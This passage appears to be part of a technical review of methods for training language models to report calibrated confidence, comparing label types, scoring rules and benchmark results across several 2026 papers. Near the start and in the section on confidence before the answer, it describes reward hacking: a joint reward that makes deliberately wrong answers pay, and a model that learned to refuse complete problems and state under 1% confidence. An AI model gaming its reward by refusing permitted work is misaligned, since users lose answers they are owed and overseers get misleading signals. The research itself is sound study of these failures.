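and a separate reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and the answer. The labels come from the current model, so they don't go out of date as the model improves.

Ma and colleagues separate the two rewards because they can conflict. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, changes that make right answers more likely also raise its confidence. Separate rewards also remove an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a joint reward can create this incentive if it gives squared error more weight than correctness. With a weight of 2, a model that tries a question it has a 20% chance of getting right, and states 20% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. A deliberately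 wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets 0.

The case for including the success rate, p, in the label is that it makes training less noisy. Absolute error pushes the stated confidence up or down with the same force at any distance from the label. With binary labels, the push is upward with probability p and downward otherwise, so its variance is 4p(1 − p). Ma and colleagues prove that this variance falls to zero if the label is the accuracy of the whole group of answers to a question.

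The proof assumes that the group's accuracy is exactly p, but the accuracy of eight answers can differ from p. Suppose p = 0.5. If the model states 95%, the per-question label is higher only when all eight answers are right, so the push is almost always downward and its variance is 0.02, compared with 1 for a binary label. If the model states 60%, the label is higher in 36% of groups, and the variance is 0.93. Using the success rate therefore removes most of the noise when the stated confidence is far from p, but very little when it is close.

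A steadier training signal is useful only if it moves the model toward the right confidence, and absolute error is not a proper scoring rule for binary labels. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected absolute error of a stated confidence c is p + (1 − 2p)c. This is linear in c, so it is lowest at c = 1 if p is above 0.5 and at c = 0 if p is below 0.5. With a per-question label, expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the possible labels, which is close to p.

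Mixed labels still reward some overconfidence. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.7, and right and wrong answers look alike to it. With many samples, 70% of the mixed labels are 0.85 and 30% are 0.35. The expected absolute error is 0.15 for a stated confidence of 85% and 0.21 for 70%, so the reward favors overconfidence. Training on text produces the same distortion. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives the right average confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but Tan and colleagues point out that the reward Ma and colleagues use is not proper.

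### Results of DCPO

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using five values of L. The training answers occur in their natural proportions, so this test doesn't have the flaw of the balanced set. The table gives averages over five mathematics test sets.

| L | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
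| 1 (per-question) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Mixing the labels hardly improved calibration over binary labels, but both did clearly better than the per-question label. Accuracy was about two points higher at L = 0.5 than at L = 0, a small difference on tests of this size. Ma and colleagues also report that training updates varied less in size with mixed labels than with binary ones, as expected from the variance argument. Separating the rewards mattered more than choosing between mixed and binary labels, since without separation the ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

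The per-question label did badly only on the harder tests. On MATH-500, where the model answered about 90% of the problems correctly, it had the lowest ECE of the three main versions (0.038, against 0.049 for L = 0.5 and 0.068 for binary labels) and the highest AUROC. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult American competition, its ECE was 0.433, against 0.130 for L = 0.5 and 0.141 for binary labels, and its AUROC was 0.836, against 0.951 and 0.723. These values are uncertain because a year of AIME has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each four times. But the pattern is plausible, because a model that bases its confidence only on the question can't lower it when a particular solution goes wrong.

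Ma and colleagues report that DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which uses binary labels and squared error. Wang and colleagues reran both methods on Qwen3-8B and allowed longer responses. The table shows their results out of 100.

| Reward | Starting model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: Brier score | Other questions: AUROC | Other questions: Brier score |
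|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label, squared error | Original | 65.3 | 82.4 | 14.4 | 69.4 | 31.1 |
| Mixed label, absolute error (DCPO) | Original | 64.7 | 78.2 | 14.7 | 68.1 | 32.9 |
| Binary label, squared error | Trained on mixed labels | 67.2 | 86.3 | 12.8 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Mixed label, absolute error (DCPO) | Trained on mixed labels | 64.8 | 85.1 | 12.8 | 72.8 | 21.7 |

DCPO's advantage in accuracy disappeared, and when training started from the original model, its AUROC in mathematics was four points lower than the other method's. That gap is much larger than the standard deviation over three runs, which was about 0.4 points for each method. The two methods differ in their labels, their error measure and the separation of the rewards, so the lower AUROC can't be attributed to mixed labels alone. Finlay and colleagues compare labels under a shared training procedure and argue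 that confidence stated after an answer should be trained on the binary label alone.

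## Does the right label depend on whether confidence comes before or after the answer?

With a mixed label, one number has to describe both the question and the answer. Finlay and colleagues propose CALIBER, a method that uses two numbers. The model states its confidence before it starts to reason and again after it has answered, and each statement has its own label.

### The argument for matching the label to the moment

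If the model states its confidence before it starts to reason, it can use only the question. All its attempts at "47 x 83" begin from the same text, so its confidence can at best reflect that about 20% of them succeed, and the per-question label is the right match. After answering, the model can also use its reasoning and its answer, so the binary label fits better.

In one example from Finlay and colleagues, a question describes a flu outbreak that reaches 196 people after two rounds of infection. The model first stated 80% confidence. It then set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, guessed 14 (the correct answer is 13) and stated 30% confidence. A per-question label would have been the same for this answer as for a correct answer to the same question.

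The two possible mismatches aren't equally serious. Let p be the question-level probability, a the answer-level probability, and N the number of graded answers per question. Under squared error, the best confidence is the average label given what the model knows at that moment:

| Moment of the statement | Best confidence with binary labels | Best confidence with per-question labels |
|---|---|---|
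| Before the answer | p | p |
| After the answer | a | a/N + (1 − 1/N) × p |

If the model states its confidence before the answer, binary labels are only noisier, and the model should still learn p from enough of them. Per-question labels pull the confidence almost all the way to p when it comes after the answer. For example, the double-checked answers to "47 x 83" would have an average label of only about 22% with N = 32. The bottom row is the formula for the average mixed label with L = 0 and L = 1, which Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*.

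### Reward targets and supervised labels

Finlay and colleagues use these labels as reward targets in reinforcement learning. At each training step, the model writes 32 responses to a question and a program grades them. The reward for a confidence statement is 1 minus its squared distance from the label. Training then makes a response more likely if its total reward is above the average for that question.

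The best values in the table carry over to supervised training with a squared-error loss, because they depend only on the average label. Several other features of the method don't carry over, including labels that stay up to date as the model changes.

Comparing each response with the others also creates a problem that supervised training doesn't have. If all 32 responses state 80% before answering, they all get the same reward for it, and the model learns nothing from the label. In supervised training, a shared label changes the model even if the model always writes the same number. Finlay and colleagues found that the first confidence statement collapsed to a few values early in training and never recovered. They therefore began by training only that statement, for 400 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one.

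Binary labels are easier to use in reinforcement learning, where the squared error is computed on the number the model states. The advice to use binary labels when confidence comes after the answer also applies to supervised training, but only with a numerical loss such as ConfTuner's or with averaging over the confidence tokens.

### Three labels for confidence stated after the answer

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They rebuilt simplified versions of earlier methods so that all methods had the same starting model, training algorithm, squared-error reward and number of responses per question. The test sets were 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (hard factual questions, of which the models answered only about 5% correctly).

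Three of the rebuilt methods state confidence only after the answer and differ only in the label.

| Model and test set | AUROC: binary | AUROC: per-question | AUROC: mixed | ECE: binary | ECE: per-question | ECE: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.753 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.059 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.601 | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.141 |
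| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.464 | 0.540 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.618 | 0.733 | 0.697 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.839 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.119 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.599 | 0.437 | 0.492 | 0.374 |

These results don't support the argument for binary labels after the answer. The binary label never had the best AUROC or ECE of the three labels. The per-question label had a higher AUROC than the binary label in seven of the eight rows and was two points lower in the other, the larger model in mathematics. With 1,000 problems, each AUROC in mathematics has a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.015, so that difference could be due to chance.

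The mathematics results also look somewhat better than they should for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to test. They saved a version every 100 steps and kept the one with the best combined rank in ECE and AUROC. They didn't use the other three sets to choose, so those sets are the cleaner test. Even there, one of the largest gaps, in AUROC on GPQA, is hard to interpret. The 30B model answered only 43% of the GPQA questions correctly when trained on binary labels, against 59% with per-question labels, so the two AUROC values are calculated from quite different sets of answers.

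### Swapping the labels

CALIBER's second confidence statement had an ECE of 0.028 in mathematics at 7B, well below the 0.059 of the best method in the table, and 0.022 at 30B. But it was trained with the same binary label that did poorly in the table. The improvement must come from something else, such as the first statement, which is in the model's context when it writes the second.

To test whether the match matters, Finlay and colleagues trained a version with the labels swapped, so that it learned the first statement from binary labels and the second from per-question labels. The table gives results for the second statement.

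| Model and test set | ECE: swapped | ECE: matched | AUROC: swapped | AUROC: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.640 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
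| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.256 | 0.111 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.536 | 0.399 | 0.698 | 0.673 |

In mathematics, the results were mixed at 7B and clearly favored the matched labels at 30B. On the three sets unlike the training data, the matched labels had a lower ECE at both sizes and a higher AUROC in four of the six comparisons. So on unfamiliar questions, matching mainly brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, and did less to improve how well confidence ranked the answers.

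This is the best evidence for the argument, but the swap changes both labels at once, so it can't show which one matters. The training schedules also differ. Finlay and colleagues describe the swapped run as 400 steps of preliminary training followed by 100 steps with all the rewards. CALIBER used the same schedule at 7B, but at 30B, where most of the largest gaps in ECE appear, it used 100 preliminary steps followed by 400 with all the rewards. The preliminary stage also rewarded correct answers in the swapped run but not in CALIBER.

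Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first statement may help on unfamiliar questions because it makes the model estimate the question's difficulty separately. The confidence values fit this explanation at 7B but not at 30B.

| Model, test set and answers | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics, right | 79% | 84% |
| 7B, mathematics, wrong | 63% | 55% |
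| 30B, mathematics, right | 94% | 87% |
| 30B, mathematics, wrong | 91% | 65% |
| 30B, SimpleQA, right | 88% | 53% |
| 30B, SimpleQA, wrong | 88% | 44% |

The larger model's first stated confidence averaged about 90% on every test set, although its accuracy ranged from 5% to 82%. It had learned almost nothing about difficulty that it could state in advance, so a good first estimate doesn't explain its improved calibration on the unfamiliar sets.

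### How a shared label can still rank answers

Part of the reason for the per-question label's good AUROC may be that most of the variation in correctness lies between questions, not between responses to the same question. Yang and colleagues call a confidence "capability-calibrated" if it equals the model's success rate on the question and "response-calibrated" if it matches the correctness of a single response. We can calculate the split between the two kinds of variation from their figures for each model's accuracy and for the score of a random guess. AIME here means the 90 competition problems from 2024 to 2026.

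| Model and test set | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | Share between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 0.192 | 0.047 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 83% | 0.086 | 0.055 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 21% | 0.112 | 0.053 | 68% |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 65% | 0.158 | 0.069 | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 69% | 0.117 | 0.096 | 55% |

If Qwen3-8B stated its exact probability of answering each TriviaQA question correctly, its Brier score would be 0.047, the variance within questions. If it always stated 60%, its score would be 0.239. Training on labels that reflect only question difficulty can therefore lower the Brier score substantially on this dataset.

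With the same kind of label, a 30B model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.787 in mathematics when stated after the answer, but 0.508 when stated only before it. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning reveals difficulty that the question doesn't, though nobody appears to have tested this directly. False starts and failed checks are more common on hard questions, so a model can use them to predict a per-question label.

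Suppose half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, and the model can't tell the two groups apart by reading the questions. Its reasoning is free of false starts in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The table shows what the model would learn from each kind of label, given many samples per question.

| Reasoning | Average binary label | Average per-question label |
|---|---|---|
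| No false starts | 86% | 70% |
| False starts | 27% | 48% |

Training on either label makes the model less confident after a false start, and the AUROC is 0.80 in both cases, even among answers to the same question. The per-question label only makes the confidence values with and without a false start too close together, which gives an ECE of 0.18. If the model could recognize the hard questions immediately, false starts would not help it predict the per-question label any better, so it would state the same confidence for right and wrong answers to a question.

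The hypothesis predicts that per-question labels worsen calibration more than ranking. In the comparison of three labels, training on per-question labels gave a higher ECE than training on binary labels in only four of eight cases, so the data don't clearly confirm this prediction. AUROC among answers to the same question would be a better test. Finlay and colleagues drew at least three responses to every test question but report AUROC only over whole test sets.

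### COREA's comparison

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, also used per-question labels for confidence stated after the answer. Their system, COREA, pairs a small model with a large one. They trained the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 16,000 mathematics problems with eight responses per question, and compared both kinds of label under three error measures, averaging the results over six test sets.

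| Error measure in the reward | ECE: per-question | ECE: binary | AUROC: per-question | AUROC: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Squared error | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The per-question label did better only under absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule for binary labels. Binary labels did better under the other two measures, as the argument for matching predicts. But the squared-error result is suspiciously poor. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to unstable training and a fixed stopping point, and Finlay and colleagues did not have these problems with the same combination.

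Sampling more responses per question didn't help either. Going from 4 to 32 responses should reduce the label's standard error by about two thirds, but the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.65, so label noise evidently wasn't what limited this model.

Having a model write its confidence as text may hide differences between labels. Zhang and colleagues report that their model still stated only a few distinct values after training. Fan and colleagues found the same in models trained on binary and on mixed labels, and right and wrong answers often shared a value. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens.

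### Confidence stated only before the answer

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, which trains a model to state its confidence before it answers. The label is the fraction of the model's responses to the question in the current training step that are correct. A reward based on squared error applies only to the confidence tokens, and a separate reward for correctness applies only to the answer tokens.

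The table compares CoCA on Qwen2.5-7B with two methods that need at least one answer before they can produce a confidence. One measures agreement among several sampled answers, and the other trains confidence on binary labels with a squared-error reward.

| Test questions | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: after the answer, binary | AUROC: before the answer, per-question | Tokens needed for each, in the same order |
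|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 9,549 / 840 / 10 |
| Code | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1,996 / 209 / 10 |
| Factual | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1,685 / 122 / 10 |

In mathematics, stating confidence after the answer instead of before it raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.85, as one would expect if the reasoning contains evidence about whether the answer is correct. On code and factual questions, CoCA did slightly better than the method with binary labels and used a small fraction of the tokens.

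These results are much better than those of the confidence-first model that Finlay and colleagues rebuilt, whose AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.606 at 7B and 0.495 at 30B. They applied one combined reward to the whole response. When Li and colleagues did the same with CoCA, its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on code but hardly changed on mathematics. The weak results at 30B may therefore reflect how the reward was applied to the confidence tokens, rather than a limit on how well confidence can be judged from the question alone.

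The incentive to answer wrongly on purpose also appeared in practice when Li and colleagues trained one model for correctness first and then for confidence alone. The model learned to state a confidence below 1% and refuse to answer, for example by asking for more context on a complete algebra problem. If every response to a question is a refusal, the success rate is zero, so a stated confidence below 1% is almost exactly right. Supervised training that covers only the confidence tokens doesn't reward this, because the answers behind the labels are fixed.

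The closest supervised equivalent is a baseline that Zhang and colleagues call a router. They sampled eight answers per question and trained a separate copy of the small model to read only the question and write the share of those answers that were correct. The router's average AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the model that stated its confidence after answering.

Other supervised predictors did better than CoCA on familiar questions. Li and colleagues trained a probe and a small model to predict correctness from the question. For the 7B model in mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the small model 0.83, both higher than CoCA's 0.71 in that comparison. On code and factual questions, neither exceeded 0.64, while CoCA reached 0.72 and 0.69 respectively.

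Yang and colleagues found a similar limit for linear probes trained on question-level success rates. On TriviaQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B had a mean squared error of 0.116 against the measured success rates. The model's own stated confidence had an error of 0.246, worse than the 0.192 from always predicting the average accuracy. But a probe trained on trivia had an error of 0.241 on GSM8K, compared with 0.038 for one trained on GSM8K.

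### Which decisions need which probability

Deciding whether to trust one answer requires the answer-level probability, but the number of answers to sample depends on the question-level probability, p. If a program can check answers, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and one more attempt adds p(1 − p)^k. Yang and colleagues give each new attempt to the question where it adds the most. For "10 x 10", the first attempt adds 0.95 and the second only 0.0475. For "47 x 83", even the seventh attempt adds 0.052, so the hard question should get seven attempts before the easy one gets a second. Confidence in a particular answer cannot help plan the first attempts, because it is available only after an attempt has been made.

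In their tests, allocation based on the true success rates solved the most problems at every budget, and allocation based on the probe beat an equal split. For gpt-oss-20b, the confidence the model stated before answering worked about as well as the probe.

Routing, which means choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one, can use either probability. A router that chooses before any model has answered needs the question-level probability. In COREA, the small model answers every question first, and the large model takes over if the small model's stated confidence is below a threshold. This decision is about a particular answer, so it needs the answer-level probability, even though Zhang and colleagues trained the confidence on per-question labels.

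Compared with using the large model alone, COREA reduced costs by 21.5% on unfamiliar mathematics problems and by 16.8% on other questions, and lost 1.7 points of accuracy on each. On problems like those in training, it saved only 6.7%, because it called the large model for 60% of them and the small model's answers added to the cost. The separate router halved the cost but lost between 5 and 8 points of accuracy. Each system used a single threshold here, so these results give only one point on each system's trade-off curve between cost and accuracy.

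The threshold was the large model's average accuracy, which is only a rough rule. An ideal rule would compare the probability that the small model's answer is correct (answer-level) with the probability that the large model would answer the same question correctly (question-level). If these probabilities are 20% and 25%, passing the question on takes much more compute for a gain of only five percentage points.

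A model that states its confidence both before and after answering could also help a program decide what to do with a doubtful answer. If the first confidence is high and the second is low, the attempt probably went wrong and another is worthwhile. If both are low, a stronger model is the better choice. CALIBER provides both numbers, but its 30B version would nearly always lead the program to try again, because its first confidence was close to 90% even on questions it almost never answered correctly.
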